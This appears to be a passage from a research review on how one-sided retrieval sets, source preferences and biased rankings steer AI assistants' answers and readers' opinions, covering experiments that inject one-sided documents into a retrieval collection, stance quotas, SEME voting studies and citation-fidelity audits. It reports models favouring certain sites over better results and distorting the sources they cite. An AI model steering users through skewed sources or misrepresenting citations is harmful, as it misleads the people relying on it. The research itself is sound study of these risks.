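With the original collection, Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043, meaning it gave nine more answers in favour than against. The table shows its scores after the additions. The first column is the average share of a topic's ProCon documents that were added. Even the largest addition was less than 0.6% of the whole collection.

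| Share of added documents | Score when all were in favour | Score when all were against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The effect grew at every step in both directions. At 18.9%, Opus 4.8 gave 78 more answers in favour than against in one copy, and 68 more against than in favour in the other. Raising the surplus in favour from nine to 78 required at least about 35 answers to change, since each switch from against to in favour adds two to the surplus. The evidence is weaker at 6.4%, where the 95% confidence interval for the favourable copy (+0.014 to +0.215) excludes zero but includes the original +0.043.

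Yang and colleagues also tested four other models at 18.9%. They don't report original scores for them, so the gap between the two copies is the safest comparison. The gap was 0.81 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.79 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, and 0.41 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.70 for Opus 4.8. Gemma was the most resistant, mainly because the opposing documents moved its score only to −0.095.

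The instructions probably made the effect larger than it would be in a commercial assistant, because they required the model to use only the retrieved documents and forbade it to refuse or to complain that the evidence was insufficient. A model allowed to draw on its own knowledge, or to mention that its sources seemed one-sided, might have changed its answer less.

### How closely answers follow the passages

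A label with three values misses differences of degree. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, use a continuous measure. An encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. They take several passages that answer the same question from different points of view and find the direction along which the embeddings vary most. Since the topic is constant, this direction should mainly reflect stance. The polarization score of a passage d is its position along that direction:

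PS(d) = u · E(d)

where E(d) is the embedding and u is a vector of length one that points in the direction. Wu and Saxena checked the score on 350 passages about 50 questions, which GPT-5.2 had rated on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. The average rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two methods put the passages in exactly the same order.

They then compared retrieved passages with answers on 452 open-ended questions, using Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1. Before any additions, the average score of the answers was close to that of the passages. When accurate but one-sided additions shifted the passages, the answers shifted the same way, by comparable amounts in all three models, even though the prompt asked the models to think critically. An automated fact-checker would not have helped, because it found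 support for 73% to 79% of the checkable sentences in the added passages, compared with 63% in the original ones.

An answer that reuses the wording of its passages will tend to have an embedding similar to theirs, whatever it concludes. Wu and Saxena's result is therefore better evidence that answers reproduce the balance of their sources than that they endorse one side. Yang and colleagues' labels provide some evidence about endorsement, because they concern the position an answer takes.

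### From adding documents to removing them

A source rule usually removes documents, whereas these experiments add them, but the two are nearly equivalent when the context holds only a few documents. In Yang and colleagues' collection, an average topic had about 18 ProCon documents on each side. Adding seven in favour makes the ratio 25 to 18, and removing five against makes it 18 to 13, which is almost the same. The model reads only five documents in either case. Wu and Saxena measured directly how added passages displace original ones. After they added one, five or ten passages per question, an ordinary search lost between 15% and 98% of the relevant original passages from its top five.

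The comparison is imperfect, partly because the added documents ranked unusually well. Those in favour took an average of 1.74 of the five places (35%), although they were only 19% of the ProCon documents on their topics. The document that replaces a removed one may be less relevant or may even make the same argument, in which case removal could have a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

A source selection rule could have a much larger effect than adding documents to a collection, because it can remove one side completely, which no number of additions can do. If the context had room for every document, additions would displace nothing, but a rule that removed the opposing documents would still leave the model without them.

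*MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) comes closest to testing complete removal. Nine models received human-written ProCon arguments with neutrally worded questions on up to 107 issues. Only the mix of arguments varied: none, one side only, three to one, or equal numbers. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, all its answers opposed the law. When one of four arguments was in favour, only 6.7% of them did. A source rule that removed that one favourable document could have reversed the answer almost every time.

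Most cases are less dramatic. With no arguments to read, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly divided on whether to take down historic statues. It opposed taking them down in 59.4% of answers when the arguments ran three to one against, and in 97.2% when they were all against. When the other arguments favored removal, a single opposing argument barely mattered, with support at 93.3% with it and 100% without it. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

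But every model that took the full test had some issues on which even one-sided arguments had no effect. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments. Llama 3.1 8B moved in the opposite direction to the arguments on a TikTok ban, becoming 12.2 points more favourable to it after reading only arguments against it.

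Documents can also determine whether a model takes a position. Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, but its refusals disappeared once it had arguments to read, even balanced ones. A stance score that leaves out refusals would miss this change. All of these models are now old, so the percentages should not be applied to current assistants, but Yang and colleagues found that the basic effect persists in newer ones.

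Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models short one-sided arguments on 30 topics. In one format, the share of questions on which GPT-OSS-120B mostly agreed with the arguments rose from 13% to 60%. Agreement usually fell when Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones written for a different question, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to the arguments' content and not just going along with whatever the prompt seemed to favour.

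Even so, most answers that had been negative or neutral stayed that way. There was also no clear trend with the number of arguments, which seems at odds with the steady increase that Yang and colleagues found. But the number of arguments varied from question to question, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the topic. The arguments were also all on one side, whereas Yang and colleagues increased one side's share of a mixed collection.

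### Preferences for named sources

In all these experiments, a researcher changed the mix of sources. A model can also change it by favouring some publishers over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects reports from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each event, a model had to choose one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

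Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it.

Search agents show similar preferences when they find the options themselves. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. They compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated the order so that each result appeared in every position. All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others for all three kinds of request. The models largely agreed on which sites, although their preferences could be hard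 to explain. For example, all 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

These preferences could outweigh the quality of the result. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time.

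Preferred sites might still have had better results in ways the requirements missed, so Song and colleagues also swapped the site names and addresses between results and left the rest of the text unchanged. The model was 9 to 21 percentage points more likely to choose an academic paper under a preferred name than under a disfavoured one, and 19 to 65 points more likely to choose a product. In a separate test, they hid all names and addresses and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of disfavoured sites by 5.9. In most models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change.

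Preferring one source over another can be reasonable. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but 19% for papers on computer vision. When a model cannot check a claim, the publisher's reputation is useful evidence. Reputation should count for much less when the model can compare two texts directly, and for nothing when the texts are the same.

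A preference for certain sources steers an assistant's conclusions when those sources tend to agree with one another, as politically similar news outlets do. A preference for Walmart, by contrast, doesn't affect whether the assistant says turf is safe. Favouring authorities could affect that answer if they said turf was safe and the warnings came from individuals, such as the toxicologist who wrote page P. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of conflicting facts attributed to invented sources. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, so failing to remove duplicates can also change which claim an assistant accepts.

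Training data can create such a preference even if the developer writes no rule. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with the name of a made-up shop. One shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs. After training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When the researchers reversed the association, the rate was 25% to 29%, and when the better product carried each name equally often, it was close to 50%. The training labels were based only on quality, but the models learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut.

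### A preference for AI-written text

A similar shortcut can affect the search before the answering model receives any text. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers, the models that rank documents for a query, on 14 datasets that contained both human-written passages and AI rewrites with the same meaning. They measured the human share of the top five results minus the AI share, giving higher ranks more weight, so a negative value means a preference for AI text.

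All five retrievers trained on examples labelled relevant or irrelevant favoured AI text on all 14 datasets, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight on relevance labels, and all three shifted towards AI text. On one dataset, the score for a retriever called Contriever fell from +0.280, which clearly favoured human writing, to +0.012.

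Their explanation is that passages labelled as relevant tend to be more fluent and to use slightly more specific words than the rest. AI-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways, so a retriever trained to treat these features as signs of relevance will also rank AI text higher. The features' correlations with the retrievers' scores were no stronger than 0.033, so by themselves they can explain only a small part of the ranking, and the retraining result is more convincing evidence.

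This bias would steer answers toward one side of a debate only if that side published more AI-written text than the other, for example if turf manufacturers used AI to write their safety pages while toxicologists wrote their own. It could also affect experiments that add AI-written documents, since these might rank well because of their style. Style is probably not the main reason for Yang and colleagues' results, because they used a retriever from the BGE family, and the BGE model in Huang and colleagues' tests had no consistent preference.

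### Two for, two against, one neutral

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as for, against or neutral. The system then takes the two highest-ranked documents on each side and the highest-ranked neutral one. If it can't fill a place, it searches down to rank 50, then fills any remaining places by rank alone. The researchers also added an instruction for the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side, with a warning that its documents may be unbalanced.

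The table compares this quota with other ways of choosing five documents, all with Claude Opus 4.8 and an 18.9% share of added documents. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a standard method for avoiding repetition, picks documents one at a time, rewarding relevance to the question and penalising similarity to those already picked.

| Selection method | Score, additions in favour | Added documents read | Score, additions against | Added documents read |
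|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.373 | 1.74 | −0.325 | 1.42 |
| Top five with instruction | +0.256 | 1.74 | −0.291 | 1.42 |
| Random five from top 20 | +0.330 | 1.27 | −0.234 | 1.15 |
| MMR | +0.197 | 1.05 | −0.148 | 0.90 |
| Quota | +0.153 | 1.18 | +0.038 | 0.99 |
| Quota with instruction | +0.024 | 1.18 | +0.019 | 0.99 |

Most of the improvement came from the quota. The instruction alone helped much less, which is unsurprising, since it can't supply arguments that the model hasn't read. Together they brought the score close to zero in both copies. At the smallest share of added documents, 6.4%, the improvement was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

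When the added documents were against, answers leaned further against under MMR than under the quota, even though MMR let through fewer added documents. When they were in favour, the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance. The comparison slightly favours the quota, which could search down to rank 50, while MMR had only the top 20. A selection can have fewer added documents and still be one-sided because the original documents also take sides. Suppose a selection contains one added and three original documents against, and one document in favour. Replacing the added document with another original one against would leave no added documents, but the balance would still be four to one against. MMR does not prevent this, because five different arguments for the same conclusion can be worded quite differently.

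Balancing did not seem to make ordinary answers worse. When no documents were added, another model rated the coverage of relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the quota and instruction, up from 4.0 without them. Its ratings for accuracy and source support hardly changed. Two human raters who compared 50 pairs of answers also preferred the balanced versions on average.

However, the quota depends on correct labels. On a question about electronic voting, the classifier labelled two documents in favour of voting machines as against them, because they argued for the machines by criticising online voting. The model therefore read four documents in favour, one neutral document and none against. The number of added documents it read rose from three to four. At least one of the five selected documents had the wrong label in 30% of questions when the added documents were in favour, and in 23% when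 they were against.

The quota can choose only from what the search returns, which is a more serious limitation for someone worried about hidden source rules. Yang and colleagues tested cases in which the other side was still in the collection. Suppose instead that a source rule has hidden five of the six studies that oppose turf, so the search can find only five studies, four in favour and one against. The quota takes two in favour and the one against, then fills the last two places by rank with the other two in favour. The model reads four for and one against, as it would have without the quota.

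### When the evidence is lopsided

Balancing sources by stance can also make an accurate answer less accurate. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible "despite a clear consensus or evidence favoring one side". A fixed quota would routinely create false balance on questions where most of the evidence agrees.

The turf example shows how large the error can be. With four studies in favour and six against, the probability that turf was safe was 15.5%. A quota of two studies on each side and a neutral overview would raise it to 50%. If eight studies had been in favour and two against, the same formula would give 99.4%, and the quota would again produce 50%. The formula depends only on the difference between the two counts, which the quota discards.

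The stance score does not detect this problem, because its target is zero. A system could also score zero without giving balanced answers, if it strongly favoured one side on half the questions and strongly opposed it on the other half. Yang and colleagues reasonably avoid false balance by restricting their method to questions with no single widely accepted answer, but someone has to decide which questions qualify. A manufacturer might consider turf safety an open question even if a toxicologist did not. The quota is in effect another source rule, and users would need to know when it applied.

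Some evidence supports the objection that models already know the consensus and will not abandon it because of two weak documents. Wu and Saxena found smaller shifts on questions that left less room for opinion. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not resort to false balance when users expressed doubts about scientific consensus. However, some held firm only by accident, and their resistance did not carry over reliably to other subjects or later turns in a conversation.

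However, documents backed by an instruction can overcome that resistance. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave a customised version of GPT-5.1 ten fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. They asked five questions about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory explains. Two physicists scored the ordinary model's answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. The customised model's answers, which confidently explained the constant, scored 0 or 1. The papers were unsound and the instruction ruled out comparison, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of document mix. But it does show that a model's knowledge of the consensus doesn't reliably protect its answers from the documents and instructions its developer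 supplies.

A better approach for lopsided questions would be to give the model the strongest arguments from each side and tell it how the evidence divides. On turf, it could receive two studies from each side along with the full count of four in favour and six against, which is enough for the formula to return 15.5%. The count would have to include only independent studies and be made before any source rule removed some of them.

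## How far biased selection moves readers

Before AI search assistants existed, researchers measured how biased selection affects readers by using ordinary lists of search results. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, published in 2015 by the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reports the best-known experiments. Epstein later included the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee. The paper's main finding is that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". That percentage is easy to misread, and the effect was much smaller among voters who already knew the candidates.

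### The same pages in a different order

Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 people. The first three took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be Australia's prime minister in 2010, and said which candidate they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with five pages of six results each, all linking to real web pages about the election. Afterwards they chose again. The researchers used a foreign election so that participants would be undecided, and their average familiarity with the candidates was 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

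All three groups could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a ranking that favoured neither candidate. Order mattered because people clicked more often on the higher results and spent most of their time on the first page of results.

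In the second and third experiments, Epstein and Robertson masked the bias by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page. The milder mask swapped the results in positions 4 and 27, and the stronger one swapped positions 3 and 28. To measure awareness, they asked participants whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, then searched the comments for signs that participants had noticed a bias. They did not ask about bias directly, because a leading question would have produced false positives.

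The fourth experiment used the stronger mask again, this time online with 2,100 Americans. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 general election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. The rankings they saw favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and their average familiarity with the candidates ranged from 7.7 to 8.5.

The main measure is vote manipulation power (VMP). Suppose that x people in the biased groups choose the candidate favoured by their own group's ranking before the search, and x′ do so afterwards. Then

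VMP = (x′ − x) / x

In the American online experiment, 700 people saw a ranking that favoured Gillard and 700 saw one that favoured Abbott. Before the search, 317 people in the first group chose Gillard and 384 in the second chose Abbott, so 701 people preferred the candidate their ranking favoured. Afterwards the numbers were 489 and 472, for a total of 961. The VMP is the increase of 260 divided by the original 701, or 37.1%. As a share of all 1,400 people, support for the favoured candidate rose from 50.1% to 68.6%, or 18.6 percentage points.

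| Experiment | Chose favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Rise in percentage points | Showed awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 31 of 68 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 25% |
| San Diego, milder mask | 30 of 68 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 15% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 30 of 68 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 0% |
| US online, stronger mask | 701 of 1,400 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 8.6% |
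| India | 728 of 2,150 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 0.5% |

The American online experiment is the best evidence that order alone can change votes. Measured against the control group, the rankings favouring Gillard and Abbott had almost the same effect, 18.3 and 18.9 points. The raw gains were less even, at 24.6 points for Gillard and 12.6 for Abbott, because Gillard also gained 6.3 points in the control group, perhaps because the pages made a better case for Gillard overall.

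### Where the 20% and 80% come from

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig argues that VMP exaggerates the effect because it adds up the gains from rankings that favour different candidates, while a real manipulator would favour only one. With three candidates, VMP can exceed 100%. For India, Zweig calculates that the rankings shifted between 2% and 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate. These figures describe the result better than VMP does, though a shift of that size could still decide a close election.

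Epstein and Robertson nevertheless write that a VMP of at least 20% should be fairly easy to achieve in real elections. They get close to this figure in India by excluding 56 people who moved away from the candidate their ranking favoured, which raises the VMP from 10.6% to 19.8%. They justify the exclusion by arguing that a search engine could learn which users react this way and show them something else. But the researchers identified these people by how they had reacted. Judging by the reported figures, 133 people switched towards the favoured candidate, and the 19.8% counts all of them while leaving out the 56 who switched away.

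The 80% figure is the VMP for self-described moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Epstein and Robertson examined many overlapping groups, so some were bound to produce extreme results by chance. This group was also small. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 62.5% to 97.5%, and if they calculated it the same way as the one for the full sample, only about 20 moderate Republicans had chosen the favoured candidate before the search. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, by Epstein's team, still uses the figure. It describes the 2015 paper as showing that biased results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". Even a true VMP of 80% means a net switch of only 40% of members in a group that starts out evenly divided.

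Epstein and Robertson also use VMP to estimate the largest winning margin, W, that a search engine could overturn in a race between two candidates. If i is the proportion of voters with internet access and u is the proportion of those voters who are undecided, then

W = i × u × VMP

The paper here describes VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Zweig correctly objects that it is not, but the formula still works if the undecided voters start out evenly divided. A VMP of 25% then raises the favoured candidate's share from 50% to 62.5% and lowers the opponent's to 37.5%. The gap is 25 points although 12.5% of the undecided voters have switched, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, the rankings could overturn a margin of 2%.

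The formula's assumptions are more doubtful than its arithmetic. The formula holds only if every undecided voter with internet access looks up the candidates, sees rankings as one-sided as those in the experiments, and keeps the new preference until election day.

### What warnings achieved

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and tested whether warnings would reduce the effect. The candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband. The researchers recruited participants in the last days before the 2015 British election, though 86% of them were American. A third saw no warning, a third saw a banner naming the candidate the rankings favoured, and the rest saw the banner plus a mark beside every result showing which candidate it favoured.

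Without a warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier online experiment. The banner reduced it to 22.1%. The banner with marks showing which side each result was on reduced it to 13.8%, about a third of the VMP without a warning. If about half the participants preferred the favoured candidate at the start, that candidate's support rose by roughly 20, 11 and 7 percentage points in the three conditions.

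The detailed warning seems to have worked by getting people to look further down the list. They spent more time and clicked more often around the 16th result, where the marks changed from one candidate to the other. A vaguer warning might have little effect. In an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues, described in the 2017 paper, a general notice about misleading vaccine information hardly changed people's knowledge or attitudes unless clear factual information came with it. A standing notice that an assistant can make mistakes is closer to that general notice than to a mark beside each source.

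The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between the two candidates. The researchers call this an equal-time rule and suggest that election searches might need one. On questions where the evidence is lopsided, the rule would create the same false balance as a fixed quota of documents.

The results with warnings also suggest that the measure of awareness misses some people who noticed the bias. Only 21.5% of people shown a banner announcing the bias met the researchers' standard for having noticed it, or 23.4% with the marks. Some may have overlooked the banner, but others probably read it and either weren't bothered or didn't mention it in their comments. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is a lower bound, so the 0.5% figure in India does not establish that everyone else missed the bias.

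Without a warning, the few people who showed awareness of the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than the others, with a VMP of 67.9% compared with 36.8%. Epstein's group suggests that people trust search rankings so much that they take the bias as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better. However, people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who did may have differed in other ways. With the warning banner, the pattern reversed, and VMP was 16.7% for those who showed awareness and 23.6% for those who didn't.

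### Other topics and single answers

The effect extends beyond elections. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports three experiments from 2016 with 1,137 people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. Rankings that favoured one side increased the number of people who chose that side by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking, and 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. These are rises of about 13, 15 and 10 percentage points as a share of everyone in the biased groups.

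The experiment on sexual orientation had the smallest effect, and people said they were much more familiar with the arguments on that topic than on the other two. In the 2015 American online experiment, the VMP was also lower for people who knew more about the candidates (19.3%) than for those who knew little (38.7%). A parent who has never read about artificial turf would therefore probably be easier to move than one who has followed the debate for years.

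In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of showing readers a single answer in a box above the search results, as Google sometimes does. When the results were biased, adding a box with the same bias raised the VMP only from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could have been due to chance, but people clicked on 21% fewer results. A biased box still produced a VMP of 38.6% when the results below it alternated evenly between the candidates.

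In another experiment, 1,138 people used Dyslexa, a simulated voice assistant with no list of results, to ask about Australia's 2019 election. The VMP was 43.8% after one biased answer, 59.5% after four, and 65.8% after six.

These numbers do not measure the effect of leaving out sources. The box for Gillard included the words "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", which a commercial assistant would rarely say. Dyslexa told some people that Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while the opponent, Bill Shorten, wanted more trade with Russia and China. It told others the same thing with the names swapped. An answer built from accurate but filtered sources might be less persuasive than an invented contrast. The boxes also may not have persuaded anyone. In the experiment with balanced results, people's votes shifted but their ratings of the candidates did not change significantly.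 The researchers attribute this to the lack of information in the box, but some participants may simply have followed the recommendation.

### Would the effect survive a real campaign?

In all these search experiments, people voted or gave their opinion immediately after one session. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might be temporary and that laboratory changes in attitudes sometimes last only hours. But they argue that a biased search engine would reach the same voters repeatedly over weeks or months, and they expect repetition to strengthen the new preferences. The larger shifts after several Dyslexa answers fit this prediction. So does a later paper from Epstein's group, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, which reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. These results do not show how long a preference lasts once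 the exposure stops or other messages contradict it.

Participants also couldn't argue with friends or look at another site between the search and the second vote. In the 2017 experiments they couldn't change the search query either. The researchers' best answer to this criticism is the Indian experiment, whose participants had been living through a real campaign. The effect still appeared there, but it was much smaller. Epstein's group also argues that search differs from ordinary campaigning because one company dominates it. A candidate can answer an opponent's advertisement with another, but has no comparable way to answer a biased ranking.

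Epstein and Li write that other studies have partly or fully replicated the effect many times. At least eight of the 15 works they cite for this are by Epstein and co-authors, and one of those is about people's willingness to disclose personal information. The outside studies include work on vaccination, medical treatments and online rating platforms. They support the general idea that what people see online influences their judgments, but they are weaker evidence for the size of the effect on votes. The 2017 replication had two new co-authors from Northeastern University but used the original authors' procedure.

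The largest leap is the claim that biased rankings have already decided elections. In an article for the economics site ProMarket, Epstein claimed that Google had "likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. That is roughly the share of national elections that, according to the 2015 paper, end with a margin under 3%. A biased search engine might be able to change the result of a close election, but that isn't evidence that one has done so.

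Epstein's group replies that its monitoring projects have saved more than 1.5 million pieces of online political content shown to American voters, and that this content was one-sided enough to have shifted millions of votes. Such records can provide evidence of what companies display. But estimating shifted votes from them requires an assumption about how strongly the content affects people, so all the doubts about the experiments apply here too. The records alone also cannot separate a company's choices from those of its users, since people who search differently see different results.

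### Experiments with AI answers

More recent experiments test AI-written text instead of ranked lists. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than those who saw only search results. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely, and the setting closely resembles Google's AI Overviews. People's familiarity with the issue and trust in AI also made a difference.

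*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested conversations instead, in which people discussed political topics and a budget allocation with a chatbot that had a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no bias, without knowing which. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect, although people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Some of the Dyslexa results conflict with this. Among people who heard four biased answers, the VMP was 21.7% for those who reported bias and 75.0% for the rest, but after six answers the two figures were nearly the same, so noticing that an answer is one-sided is not a dependable defence.

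*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) reports the experiment closest to hidden source selection. The researchers randomly assigned people to AI-supported search that returned information either for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing only one. The tone was either neutral or highly flattering. The bias of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already encountered ranked-choice voting.

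This experiment follows biased information as it enters the AI's search results and then changes the reader's opinion, two steps that most others study separately. The researchers preregistered it, but in the abstract they describe the main effect as strong without giving its size, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Believing that machines are objective made people more susceptible to the biased information but, puzzlingly, prior trust in AI made them less so.

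In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots improved people's political knowledge as much as their own web searches did, even when the researchers prompted the chatbot to persuade. This is more reassuring about false information than about missing information. Someone who reads four accurate studies in favour of turf will do well on a test of what those studies found, but may still reach the wrong conclusion about whether turf is safe.

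The bias in these experiments is usually much stronger than researchers have measured in real answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a field audit from the last days before the November 2026 US midterms. In their own ChatGPT accounts, 160 users in five states asked the same election questions twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers were personalised.

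With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. A personalised answer differed from an ordinary one by only about 0.1 points more than two ordinary answers differed from each other. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The partisan differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources. These results are preliminary and don't show whether the answers changed users' minds.

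The audit cannot rule out a source rule that affects everyone, because such a rule would apply with memory on or off, and comparing the two settings would not detect it. The audit suggests that personalisation slants answers only slightly, towards whichever party the user already prefers. The large shifts in the search experiments were caused by rankings that put nearly all of one side's pages first.

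### From a demoted link to a missing source

The ranking experiments moved pages without removing any. If a search engine demoted P, the toxicologist's page about artificial turf, from 3rd place to 28th, most parents would never read it, but one who kept scrolling could still find it. Parents can't find P by scrolling if a source rule removes it before an assistant writes its answer.

This makes the most successful warning, marks beside search results, difficult to copy. Those marks helped because they showed people where to find the other side. An assistant could mark its citations in a similar way, but if the rule had removed every page against turf, every citation would be marked "in favour". That might make a parent suspicious without giving them anything else to read.

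People are also less likely to notice bias in a single answer. In the experiments on other topics, where nothing masked the bias, between 29% and 50% of people noticed that the search results were one-sided. Only 4.9% of those who heard one biased answer from Dyslexa reported bias, compared with 23.5% after four answers and 40.7% after six. When the second answer favoured the other candidate, only 5.1% reported bias after four answers and 7.1% after six, while the VMPs were still 59.2% and 50.0%. A filtered answer about turf that discusses one opposing study could reassure readers in the same way.

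The experiments with ranked lists and those with single answers used different elections and material, so their percentages are not directly comparable and do not show that a missing source always moves readers further than a demoted one. A fair test would give one group a ranking with the opposing pages at the bottom, and another group an AI answer written without those pages. The AI answer might be less persuasive if it was cautious. Readers could also ask the assistant for the best evidence on the other side, although the same source rule would apply to that search too.

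## What citations and attribution tests can show

A reader who suspects that an answer about artificial turf relies on one-sided sources will probably start with its links. The reader can first check whether each cited page supports the claim next to it. Finding out whether the page influenced the answer is harder. The reader might also want to know what the model read but did not cite.

The sources that support a model's statement are not always the ones that influenced it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which looks for sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a toxicology report and concludes that turf is harmless, the report contributed to that claim without supporting it. A model may also have learned the claim from its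 training data and only afterward linked to a page that agrees, in which case the page supports the claim but did not contribute to it.

### Distorted and unsuitable citations

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether cited pages support the claims they are cited for. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, covering subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They put each question to ten search-enabled models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, then downloaded the pages the models cited. This gave them 761,495 citations for which they could compare the question, the sentence carrying the citation and the text of the page.

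The language model GPT-4o mini scored how faithfully each sentence reflected the page it cited, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 30.6% of citations that scored 1 or 2 were counted as distortions. In most of these, the page did not contain the claim at all. Seo and colleagues also rated whether each type of source was credible enough for the subject, using a table that specialists had checked. By this standard, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources.

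Citing unsuitable sources and distorting sources were often problems in different models. Unsuitable sources made up 8.0% of GPT-5's citations, but it distorted 42.3% of the sources it cited. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. These models are no longer current, so the percentages may not apply to today's assistants.

Checking one link is not enough to verify an answer. Claude Sonnet distorted 13.1% of its sources, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one distortion. Depending on the model, between 71% and 96% of answers had at least one bad citation when every kind of failure was counted, including a small number of pages whose purpose did not fit the question.

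An answer's conclusion is also a poor guide to the quality of its citations. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed the fidelity test.

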